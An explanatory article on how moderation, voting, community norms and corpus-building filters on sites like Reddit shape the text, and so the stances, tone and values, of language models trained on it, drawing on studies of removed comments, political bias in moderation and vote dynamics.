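# How moderation, voting and community norms on websites shape the values of language models trained on their text

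## How does a forum post become training text, and where is it filtered?

A large language model learns to write by predicting text that people have already written, much of it on websites. Moderators on those sites delete some posts, readers vote others up or down, and community norms influence what members write in the first place. Companies and research groups that gather web text for training then select from what remains. It is hard to tell whether the earlier sorting affects the finished model's political positions, tone or moral judgments. Hardly any study follows a moderation decision from the forum into a model, so most answers combine findings from separate fields.

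### Predicting text, then playing an assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text called the corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Given a forum argument, for example, it writes another reply. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and judgments about which answers people prefer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one particular character, the helpful "AI Assistant".

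The quantity that pretraining pushes down is easy to state:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | all the text before it)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probability distribution and that of the training text. The loss and the divergence differ only by a constant that training cannot change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words "the new rule is" are followed by "fair" 65 times in 100 and by "unfair" 35 times. A model that gives the two words equal odds has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives them 65% and 35% has a loss of 0.65, which is the lowest possible whether or not the rule is fair.

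Real models only approximate this ideal. The text they produce also depends on the text that comes before it, so a passage that reads like a gardening forum leads to gardening-forum replies, even if gardening is a small part of the corpus. A filter on forum posts can therefore change both how common a view is overall and what a certain kind of page sounds like.

The choice of corpus measurably affects how well a model does on tests. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models of three sizes from scratch on four web corpora with the same training recipe. On all ten tests, models did better when the word frequencies in their corpus were closer to those in the test. Because corpora differ in many ways, the researchers then varied the selection within a single corpus, keeping the documents whose vocabulary was closest to that of a group of seven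 tests. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit reduction in mismatch, while scores on four other tests showed no trend. These results make it plausible that dropping a class of posts would shift a model's opinions, but the study measured only vocabulary and test performance.

### What "values" can mean for a model

Researchers have to infer a model's values from its answers, and they use the word "values" for several different measurements. A stance is the side a model takes on a disputed question such as rent control. Tone is the manner of its answers, such as how readily it turns sarcastic. Moral judgment shows in what the model calls wrong when someone describes a case. Some researchers also give models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A disposition is a stable tendency in any of these, or in a model's willingness to comply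 with requests.

A filter may change the tone of a text without changing the opinions or values it expresses, so it matters which of these a study measured. A moderator who enforces politeness, for example, might change the tone of a forum's political threads but hardly affect the balance of opinion in them. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an assistant's surface behaviour from its "apparent values, beliefs, and ethics". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on what persists across settings, since someone may write formally at work and casually to friends while holding the same values.

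Personality scores deserve the least trust. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 post-trained models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Such inventories include opposing items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and rejects the second, so across people the two kinds of item correlate negatively (from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait). Across models they correlated positively (from +0.61 to +0.81), because models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item. The researchers attribute 81–90% of the differences between models to a general lean toward one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the differences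 between people. A finding that some training text made a model "more neurotic" would need checking for this lean before anyone built on it.

A different difficulty with stances is that a model may decline to take one. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test that uses politicians' social media posts, base models from three families gave neutral responses at most 5.1% of the time, while their post-trained versions did so 11.4% to 22.1% of the time.

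Even the phrase "its values" is imprecise for a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting the next turn of a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it, including their goals, style and dispositions. A base model that has learned from millions of writers can therefore continue a post in its author's voice, whether the author is a socialist or a libertarian. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested something similar by having three base models answer 59 economic survey questions in an interview format, sometimes after an earlier turn had identified the speaker as, say, a Republican or a Protestant. They then compared the spread of answers with a real American survey. The base models came closer to the human spread than their post-trained versions did in every comparison. They also reproduced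 much of the pattern of differences between groups, though they shrank the differences to roughly 70% of their real size.

A base model's answers are a rough guide to the mix of views in its corpus, but the percentage of answers expressing a view is not a reliable measure of that view's share of the corpus. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to pick among options with stated probabilities. All three base models they tested failed to match those probabilities on both of the lopsided five-option tasks, although they did better on average than their post-trained counterparts.

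An assistant speaks in a more consistent voice. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines a character from those the model learned in pretraining, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes that character's values as inherited from fragments of many speakers. If so, how forum posts are sorted matters for assistants because it affects which characters are available to select. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

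### Two routes from the website to the file

A forum post usually reaches a corpus either through a general crawl of the web or through a bulk copy of the site.

The main public crawl is Common Crawl, an archive that a small California nonprofit has been building since 2008. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) puts the share above 80% for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

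The crawler takes only some pages from each site, and in interviews with Baack the organisation's director and main engineer both rejected the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet. It takes more pages from sites with a higher harmonic centrality, a score that counts the links leading to a site from elsewhere, with direct links counting most. A well-connected forum therefore contributes more pages than an obscure one. Some large platforms, including Facebook, block the crawler altogether. The archive stores each page's code and a plain-text extract. Its staff fight spam but otherwise deliberately do not curate the content, because, the director said, a researcher measuring hate speech would want the hate speech left in. Developers filter the text later. But the crawler can only fetch a page as it stands that day, so posts that moderators have already deleted are missing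 before developers start filtering.

A dump is a bulk copy of one site's posts, often with their scores and dates. The best-known example comes from Reddit, a site made up of topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) released 651 million submissions (the posts that open a thread) and 5.6 billion comments from almost 2.9 million subreddits. Each monthly file has one post per line, with its text, author, subreddit, date, score and time of collection. The score, also called karma, is upvotes minus downvotes, and Reddit alters it slightly to hinder spam bots. Researchers still use these records. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) drew its Reddit data from a copy shared through a file-sharing service for academics.

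Few builders of training corpora publish their methods. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) did so for *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. For the Reddit portion, they started with 378 million posts from the Pushshift files. They tried joining each thread into a single document, but small test models did better when every post was a separate document, so they separated replies from the posts they answered. They then removed short posts, posts with low scores, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from a long list of subreddits. After that, they filtered for toxic language and duplicates. The remaining Reddit text made up under 3% of the corpus.

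### Three filters, and the posts nobody writes

"Moderation" can mean nearly everything a community does to govern itself. Grimmelmann (2015), for example, divides it into exclusion, pricing, organizing and norm-setting. A narrower division into moderators, voters and norms is more useful for tracing text into a corpus, because each leaves different evidence.

Moderation, in the narrow sense, means removing posts and banning users under a site's rules, whether a person or software does it. It acts on existing text, and a removed post is normally no longer public. Voting leaves the text in place and gives it a score. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) treats votes as "distributed moderation" because they let ordinary users highlight what they approve of and hide what they do not. However, a downvoted comment is left out of a corpus only if someone later filters it out by score, or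 if its low rank keeps it off the page that a crawler fetches. Community norms are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about which posts are acceptable. They work through example and criticism, and mostly affect what users choose to write about and how they word it before they post.

These filters can substitute for one another. In interviews for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), Reddit users explained that small subreddits manage with few rules because votes, direct rebukes and shared habits serve the same purpose. A subreddit where moderators remove almost nothing may still be tightly filtered.

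A fourth effect, and the hardest to observe, is that people may not write a post they expect to be deleted or voted down. In a version of this that social scientists call the spiral of silence, people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes the minority look even smaller. Some evidence suggests that stricter moderation does not always lead to more silence. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a study of unspoken opinions on Reddit, cites earlier work in which, in moderated spaces, people were more willing to post and to share things that left them vulnerable. On that basis, it hypothesizes that active moderation helps people with unpopular views speak up.

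### The chain as a product

These steps combine into a simple formula. For any viewpoint,

share of the corpus ∝ share written × share surviving moderation × share passing a vote threshold × share captured × share kept by the dataset builder

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the product for each viewpoint and divide it by the total. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, views A and B start with 10,000 posts each, and the crawl or dump captures them all.

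| Step | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Survive moderation (90% and 80%) | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Pass the vote threshold (40% and 30%) | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Captured (all) | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Kept by the dataset builder (10% and 8%) | 360 | 192 |

View A ends up with 360 of the 552 remaining posts, so an even split has become about 65 to 35, although the two views' pass rates differ by at most ten percentage points at each stage. The balance depends only on the ratio between the pass rates, which is 1.125 for moderation, 1.33 for votes and 1.25 for curation. Multiplied together, these leave 1.875 posts from view A for each post from the other view. The dataset builder discards at least 90% of the posts from each view, but if it had kept 9% of each, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40, as it was after voting.

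The example assumes equal capture for simplicity, but a crawler's access can depend on a site's viewpoint. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 58% of politically neutral news outlets told OpenAI's training crawler not to access their sites, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Forums may behave differently from news sites.

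A more serious assumption is that the steps are independent. The formula is exact if each percentage describes only the posts that passed the previous step. In practice the percentages would come from separate studies of separate samples, and multiplying them assumes that a post's chance of passing one step is unrelated to whether it passes another. If the 40% and 30% in the same invented example describe all posts, including those that moderators removed, the final split depends on which posts were removed, even when the pass rates at each step stay the same. If moderators remove only posts that would have failed at the voting step anyway, moderation doesn't affect the outcome, and the split is 62.5 to 37.5. If they remove only posts that would have been popular, such as well-liked jokes that break a rule, it is 79 to 21.

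Independence may be a fair approximation among a dataset builder's own filters. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters for web pages overlapped very little in what they removed, so the losses compounded. Independence is more doubtful between the forum's filtering and the builder's. Many builders use a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble chosen good examples. If voters chose those examples, the classifier will tend to apply the voters' taste again. The first term of the product is not independent either, because what people write depends on what they expect to happen to it. They may also reword a post to get it past a moderator, in which case the view survives in different language.

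### Why these filters are hidden

Subreddits publish their rules, and anyone can see a post's score, but the finished corpus seldom contains a record of which posts are missing and why.

Information about moderation is lost early. The main fields that Baumgartner and colleagues list for the Reddit dump include the score and the date but no reason for a removal. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) reports that the Reddit data held a short marker in place of the text of any post that a moderator or its author had removed before collection. Dataset builders who discard marked posts, as Soldaini and colleagues did, also lose this evidence that a post existed, and there is no marker for posts that people decided not to write.

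Corpus documentation seldom describes which opinions moderators removed. Two papers from 2026 discuss moderation without giving this information. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026), which presents a corpus of 30 billion words from Italian discussion boards, mentions that many of the boards had moderators only to warn that offensive language may remain. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which presents a Dutch-first collection, counts moderation as a merit. The collection avoids Reddit and uses mostly "heavily curated and moderated content" in the hope of reducing bias.

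People can check a decision to reject text only if the text still exists, so they can't check the removal of a forum post that survives only as a marker. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators reviewed 500 sentences that automatic filters had labelled, and would have kept 88.5% of what the pretraining filters flagged. One annotator noted that removing a passage about sex work could leave some sex workers feeling unrepresented.

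## What do moderators and site rules remove?

On Reddit, paid staff, volunteers and software can all make a post disappear, and they work from different rules. The staff, whom users call administrators, enforce a site-wide policy against such things as harassment and, since June 2020, hateful content. They can suspend accounts and shut subreddits. Everyday removal falls to each subreddit's volunteer moderators, whose local rules can be very specific. r/politics, for example, accepts links only to news outlets on a published list, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) mention in *Can hate speech be banned online?*

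Many moderators first screen posts with AutoModerator, a bot that checks them against conditions the moderators set, such as a list of forbidden words. Depending on the subreddit, it deletes matching posts or holds them for a person to review. Moderators can keep the settings secret, as those of r/unpopularopinion do to stop trolls finding loopholes. According to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), members there were often confused when the bot deleted legitimate posts by mistake. Moderation logs can show whether a bot or a person removed something, and *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) uses three months of these logs from 340 subreddits. Most research on removals does not separate those made by bots from those made by people.

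Administrators can also act against a whole subreddit. *Make Reddit Great Again* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2022) describes the usual escalation. A quarantine removes the subreddit from search results and puts a warning in front of its pages. A restriction lets only approved users start threads. A ban closes the subreddit and makes its contents inaccessible on the site.

Moderators remove only a small share of comments. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits over three weeks and found that moderators had removed 1.84% of them. The rate ranged from zero to 21.74% across subreddits. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, about 72% of the removed comments contained nothing offensive, compared with 80% of those that stayed up. For example, moderators of r/halo, a subreddit about a video game, removed a comment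 from someone who was disappointed with a Halo-themed console.

Moderators leave most abuse up. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25% of Reddit comments in 2016 broke widely shared norms against anti-social behaviour, and that moderators removed one in twenty of these. For 2020, the estimates are 4.28% and one in ten. The removed anti-social comments therefore made up only 0.3–0.4% of all comments, far below the overall removal rate that Ye and colleagues measured. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that most removals were for other reasons, such as self-promotion and off-topic remarks. Politically inflammatory comments were among the anti-social comments that moderators were least likely to remove.

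### What 2.8 million removed comments had in common

Anyone who wants to read removed comments has to copy them before moderators act. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) recorded Reddit comments as users posted them from May 2016 to March 2017, then looked each one up again a day later. Reddit marked a missing comment "removed" if a moderator had taken it down and "deleted" if its author had, so the researchers could identify the moderated comments and recover the text from their own copies. They excluded non-English subreddits, subreddits with fewer than 5,000 removals, and replies to removed comments, which moderators often delete along with the parent. That left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits. The most, 184,168, came from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

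Comparing these removals directly would mostly have shown differences in topic, since comments removed from a basketball forum tend to be about basketball. So the researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit, using equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, and ran all 100 on every removed comment to predict whether each subreddit would have removed it. Software then grouped the comments into themes by vocabulary, and three people worked out which norm the comments in each theme had violated.

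Comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted would be removed revealed eight "macro" norms, which hold across most of the site. Moderators remove misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, pornographic links, verbal attacks on Reddit itself, abuse or criticism of moderators, taunts that someone is too sensitive, and "opposing political views around Donald Trump". *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) lowered the threshold to 85 classifiers and found practically the same eight norms, so the list does not depend on the exact cutoff.

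Another 21 "meso" norms apply only within groups of subreddits that moderate alike. One group of 22 subreddits, which includes r/science and r/AskHistorians, removes jokes and personal reactions. A group of 18 removes comments that only say thank you. Some subreddits delete personal anecdotes, and others delete Wikipedia links used to support an argument. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a norm violation in only one group, made up of r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. Racist slurs are a violation nearly everywhere, so a hostile comment about immigrants seems to have been much more likely to survive if it contained no slurs.

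Finally, 15 "micro" norms belong to four subreddits whose moderation is unlike any other subreddit's. For example, moderators of r/askscience remove high-school-level theories, and moderators of r/creepyPMs, a support forum for people who have received disturbing messages, remove comments that argue with the person seeking support.

Many of the meso and micro norms govern how a comment is written more than what opinion it expresses. Text from r/AskHistorians is serious partly because moderators have deleted the jokes, and a model that learns to continue such a thread would also learn to write seriously. The macro norms against slurs and hate speech are more closely related to values, though in practice much of that material is not removed.

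The method has some weaknesses. The "96 out of 100" figure comes from the predictions of classifiers whose average F1 score, which balances missed removals against false alarms, was only 71.4%. The three annotators could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 themes. A norm that nobody breaks produces no removals, so it can't show up in such data. The study period also includes the 2016 American election, when Trump was an unusually common subject.

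### Removing a subject, or removing a side

Moderators removed comments supporting Trump in some subreddits and comments opposing him in others. Chandrasekharan and colleagues believe that moderators did this because the comments derailed discussions, not because the views were universally abhorrent. Some subreddits barred the subject to avoid attracting Trump supporters from elsewhere. The researchers' example comment is a crude insult to Trump's supporters that also breaks the norm against personal attacks, so it is hard to tell from this how often moderators removed polite comments for taking the wrong side.

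Later work on the same removals suggests that a comment's subject alone was often enough to get it removed. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model for each subreddit that can estimate the chance of removal from a single word or phrase. "Trump" scored 0.79 on average. It scored 1.00 in r/Games and 0.93 in r/history, but only 0.58 in r/politics, which is close to the baseline of 0.50 because half of the training comments had been removed. A name alone doesn't express support or opposition, so the high scores in r/Games and r/history probably reflect a dislike of political talk in general. The moderators of r/unpopularopinion also removed political threads, and received furious messages about deleted Trump and Obama posts alike. They later tried confining politics to one large thread.

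Subreddit rules against politics affect a lot of political text. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimates that 12.8% of all Reddit comments are political and that about half of these appear in subreddits where politics makes up less than a quarter of the comments. Political talk in these subreddits is also less toxic than in political ones. A hobby subreddit's rule against politics is neutral between left and right, but it removes some of the site's calmer political conversation and leaves the more toxic conversation in political subreddits.

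Moderators of partisan forums do remove posts for their political views. If r/The_Donald's moderators delete criticism of Trump and an opposing forum's moderators delete praise, the effects may partly cancel out in a corpus that contains both forums. But each forum still shows a narrower range of views than people tried to post there. A model trained on that corpus could therefore learn that certain kinds of page rarely contain dissent, even if the corpus is balanced overall. Nobody has measured how much this happens.

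### Do moderators remove their opponents' comments more often?

Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan tested for political bias in comment removals on over a hundred subreddits. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that comments were more likely to be removed if their politics were opposite to the moderators', and that the bias was "not limited to any one side". The study examined more than 600 million comments, according to Dataconomy (2024). On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. If moderators in all these subreddits favour their own side, right-leaning comments would be removed somewhat more often overall, though a four-point difference in averages is small.

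People who visit a hostile forum to argue may well be ruder than the regulars, in which case even a moderator who enforced civility fairly would remove more of their comments. To distinguish this from bias against opponents, a study has to compare posts that are equally rude.

*Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues, 2018) examines 350,376 posts from a decade of debate in a group on Ravelry, a site for knitters. The group's moderators usually crossed out offending text but left it readable, so the researchers could see what the moderators had objected to. Other members could mark each post "agree" or "disagree", and the researchers counted someone as holding minority views if that person's posts drew more disagreement than agreement in most of the threads they joined. The minority in this group was conservative. The researchers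 also scored every post for the kinds of remark that most often led to moderation, such as harsh personal judgments and dismissive exclamations.

At the same level of risky language, a minority-view user's odds of being moderated were 5.7 times those of a majority-view user. But the researchers call the effect small, because the standardized difference (Cohen's d) was only 0.13. Both descriptions can be right when moderators rarely act. Suppose, with an invented base rate, that they acted on 0.5% of the majority's posts. With an odds ratio of 5.7, they would act on about 2.8% of the minority's. Minority users would have good reason to feel singled out, but 97.2% of their posts would survive, compared with 99.5% of the majority's. At this step between forum and corpus, the ratio of minority to majority posts would fall by just over 2%. It would fall far more on a forum that removed a fifth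 of all comments with the same bias.

Even this difference may not come from the moderators' own opinions. They reviewed posts that members had flagged, and a conservative who broke the rules had many more opponents ready to flag the post than a liberal did. The same text is missing from a corpus whether the moderators or the flaggers were unfair.

Evidence is mixed on whether political opponents are less civil. Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, found that hostility across party lines was more common under links to unreliable news sites than under links to reliable ones. But according to *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022), the most inflammatory exchanges on Reddit took place mainly between politically aligned communities, especially on the left, while exchanges between opposed communities tended to be calm. The paper includes the caveat that moderation may have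 distorted these results. If moderators had already deleted the rudest visitors' comments, visitors as a group would look more polite than they were.

An experiment described by Nautilus suggests that bias depends on who removes the comments. Participants who saw a political cause as part of their identity censored almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those that agreed with them. Less committed participants censored about 20% of each. This makes the bias Huang reports more plausible, but it doesn't show how many volunteer moderators resemble the first group.

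Hanley and Durumeric also compared removal rates under the two kinds of link, using Reddit data from January 2020 to June 2021. Their results show how much depends on the community:

| Where the comments appeared | Removed under unreliable links | Removed under reliable links |
|---|---|---|
| All subreddits, on average | 2.01% | 2.82% |
| r/bicycling | 19.35% | 2.01% |
| r/bitchute | 0.50% | no comments |

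Within subreddits that had links to both reliable and unreliable news, moderators removed more comments under the unreliable links. The overall averages show the opposite because unreliable links were concentrated in subreddits where moderators remove little, such as r/bitchute, named after a video site known for conspiracy theories. Unreliable links also appeared in more right-leaning subreddits, so these differences in removal could shift the political balance of the surviving text. But they are weak evidence of political bias, because comments under unreliable links were about a third more likely to be toxic than other comments in the same subreddit.

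Fair enforcement might still silence one side more than the other. Bao and Liu (2025) built a mathematical model of a platform whose users write and read posts and dislike content from the opposing camp. In the model, a moderator who removes only toxic posts, regardless of ideology, can still discourage people from writing non-toxic ones, particularly people in the ideological minority. Removal records alone aren't enough to test this theoretical result.

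### Criteria that nobody wrote down

About half of all subreddits have no written rules, and where rules exist they explain only some of the removals. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to predict removals in 97 subreddits. ChatGPT had an F1 score of 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals reached 0.81. The rules did help in some subreddits. In r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the model trained on past removals scored 0.82 there.

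The phrase scores suggest what the trained models had learned. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predicted removal, which fits a written rule against threads about one's own team. In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies predicted removal. When the researchers read the comments behind these scores, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which is hard to foresee from a rule against low-quality comments. Subreddits also differed in which insults they tolerated. Calling someone an idiot risked removal nearly everywhere, while intrusive personal advice was more acceptable in some communities. These are correlations between words and removals, and Kim and colleagues warn that some may not reflect what moderators intended.

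In their data, moderators in 16% of subreddits had removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word "mod". Few comments mention moderators, so such comments can make up a tiny part of all removals even if most of them get deleted. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) reports that the average community removes 102 posts or comments that don't mention moderators for every one that does. The 90% is also inflated, assuming it comes from the dataset that Kim and colleagues balanced to contain equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. If moderators remove about 5% of all comments, as Kim and colleagues suggest, 90% in the balanced data corresponds to roughly a third of the comments containing "mod" on the actual subreddits. That would still be a high rate, and the surviving text would contain fewer complaints about how a forum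 is run.

### What happens after a community closes

Reddit's administrators quarantined r/The_Donald, which had nearly 800,000 subscribers at its peak, in June 2019 after reports that members had incited violence. They restricted it in February 2020 and banned it on June 29, 2020, together with about 2,000 other subreddits. By then it had been inactive for weeks because many members had left for their own site, thedonald.win.

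Trujillo and Cresci followed the core users through the quarantine and the restriction, comparing their behaviour with a forecast based on their earlier activity. After the quarantine, these users wrote 27% fewer comments in the subreddit than forecast. Severe toxicity there fell at first and then climbed back. After the restriction, they started 33% fewer threads in the rest of Reddit than forecast, and 9.8% of the comments they wrote there were severely toxic, compared with a forecast of 9.5%.

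The news they shared elsewhere changed more. Among their links to politically slanted outlets, the right-leaning share rose from 51% before the quarantine to 63% after the restriction. It had been 64% inside r/The_Donald. The simplest explanation is that people began posting in other subreddits what they would once have posted in r/The_Donald, although 2020 was an election year and other things were changing too. The share of their news links going to outlets with poor factual records rose from 67% to 75%. Closing the forum thus reduced the volume of this material on Reddit and moved some of what remained into subreddits such as r/conspiracy and r/Conservative.

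Two studies of Reddit's mass ban of subreddits in June 2020 reached different conclusions about how users reacted. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) tracked nearly 17,000 regular users of 15 banned subreddits. After the ban, 15.6% stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with about 2% of a similar-sized group from large subreddits that stayed open. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko examined the banned subreddits with more than 100 daily users and found no exodus. The most devoted users of those forums wrote about 10% more comments elsewhere, an increase that came from users of the left-wing forums. Affected users also used about 20% fewer slurs outside the banned forums, a drop that came from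 users of the right-wing ones.

The studies chose their users differently, and general toxicity is a different measure from slurs. On language, Di Lizia and Shevchenko have the stronger design, because they could compare affected users with other people in the same threads. This comparison matters because the ban came during the George Floyd protests, when toxicity rose independently of it. Their result suggests that people adapted to the company they were in, so the ban would have changed Reddit's text more than the loss of the banned forums alone. Trujillo and Cresci cite earlier work by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that the r/The_Donald community became less active but more toxic and radical on its new site. A crawler that visited both sites would collect the milder text from Reddit and the harsher text from the new site.

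### Four other ways to run a site

**Stack Exchange**, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers, relies heavily on closing questions. Experienced users can vote to close a question because it duplicates another, is unclear, or would mainly attract opinions. The question usually stays readable, but nobody can answer it unless users reopen it. As a result, arguments over which programming language is best tend not to get written. Closing such questions discourages opinionated writing in general, without necessarily favouring any particular view.

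Wikipedia asks its editors to present views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, and to cite such a source for any claim that someone might challenge. Any editor can undo another's change, though the undone text normally stays in the page's history. Editors may reduce a minority opinion to a sentence about who holds it, or remove it if it lacks a good source. Much of the political argument on Wikipedia is therefore about which sources count as reliable.

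**4chan** is an anonymous message board whose moderators remove illegal material and enforce some board-specific rules, but tolerate far more abuse than moderators on most of Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues mention its /b/ board as a place where people celebrate behaviour that others consider harmful. Most threads disappear anyway as new ones push them off the board, so what a crawler finds depends largely on when it visits.

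**Chinese platforms** remove posts because the state requires it and holds them legally responsible for what users publish. They use keyword filters and large teams of censors to comply. A 2013 study by King, Pan and Roberts found that censors left much criticism of the government in place and concentrated on posts that might lead people to gather or protest, including posts that supported the government. The rules have tightened since then, and regulations in force since 2020 also encourage platforms to promote officially approved themes. When a volunteer moderator removes a subject from one Reddit forum, users can discuss it in another, but a state can remove it from every large platform in the country.

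### Rules against AI-written posts

Since late 2022, many communities have added rules about AI-generated text. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers within days of the chatbot's release because they looked convincing, were often wrong and took seconds to produce. In June 2023, many of the site's volunteer moderators went on strike after the company restricted their power to remove posts they suspected were AI-written. The company worried that moderators were penalizing people who had written their own answers. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete an article without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs of unreviewed chatbot output, such as invented references or leftover remarks addressed to the chatbot's user.

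Each subreddit on Reddit decides whether to have rules about AI. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that few had rules about AI in 2024, although the number that did had more than doubled in a year. These rules were more common in large subreddits and in those devoted to art, and moderators usually justified them by citing concerns about quality and authenticity.

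Rules against AI text work only as well as moderators can recognize it. Moderators remove posts that sound like a chatbot but miss AI posts that don't, and they may wrongly remove posts by people who write in that style. A corpus from such a forum would probably contain less writing in the typical chatbot style, but it could still contain plenty of text that a chatbot wrote.

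## What do votes reward?

Readers vote on the posts that moderators leave up. On Reddit, anyone with an account can vote each post and comment up or down once, and the site uses the score to decide what other readers see first. A high score therefore reflects both readers' approval and how many of them saw the post or comment. Anyone who uses high scores to judge what a community values has to separate the two.

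### How a score grows

Reddit ranks posts by both score and age. In the code that Reddit published until 2017, the default order for posts with a positive score depended on

rank = log₁₀(score) + (time of posting in seconds) / 45,000

Because of the logarithm, going from 1 point to 10 raises a post as much as going from 10 to 100. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a new post with 10 points ranks equally with a 100-point post that is 12.5 hours older. The earliest voters therefore have far more influence than later ones. Reddit has changed its ranking since then, and it ranks comments differently. In 2013, the site sorted replies to the same comment by their ratio of upvotes to downvotes and showed only the top 200 comments in a thread unless a reader asked for more.

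Readers pay most attention to the top of a list. *Consumers and Curators*, a 2017 study of browsing and voting on Reddit, found that users were about four times as likely to open or vote on the top post as the tenth. The top post may also be better. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate an answer's quality from its position and its earlier votes. In a politics community, the model predicts that the same answer is less likely to receive a positive vote when it appears lower down, and more likely when its existing votes are mostly positive.

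Early comments have an advantage too, which *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) examines in mental health forums on Reddit. To account for the extra time early comments have to collect votes, the researchers simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and picked at random from the comments already there. The real votes were more concentrated on early comments than the simulated votes, so extra time explained only part of the advantage.

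Most contributions attract almost no votes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) found that, in a large sample from 2013 and 2014, most posts finished with a score of 2 or less and most comments never received a vote. A low score usually means that few people voted, not that the community rejected what someone wrote.

### What one random vote can do

To test whether people follow earlier votes, researchers have to cast some votes regardless of quality. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this on an unnamed news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave 4,049 randomly chosen new comments an upvote and another 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone. Readers later cast 308,515 votes on these comments, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

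The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. The artificial downvote had no clear effect on the final score, because upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair judgment cancelled out the further downvotes it attracted.

An early upvote could lead to more upvotes by changing readers' opinions or by attracting more generous voters. The researchers could compare the two explanations because they observed the same users repeatedly. Taylor (2013) reports in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that there was little evidence that upvotes attracted a different type of voter, and concludes that changed opinions were at least part of the effect. Visibility is an unlikely explanation because the site listed comments by recency. MIT News reports that upvotes snowballed in politics, business, and culture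 and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" section.

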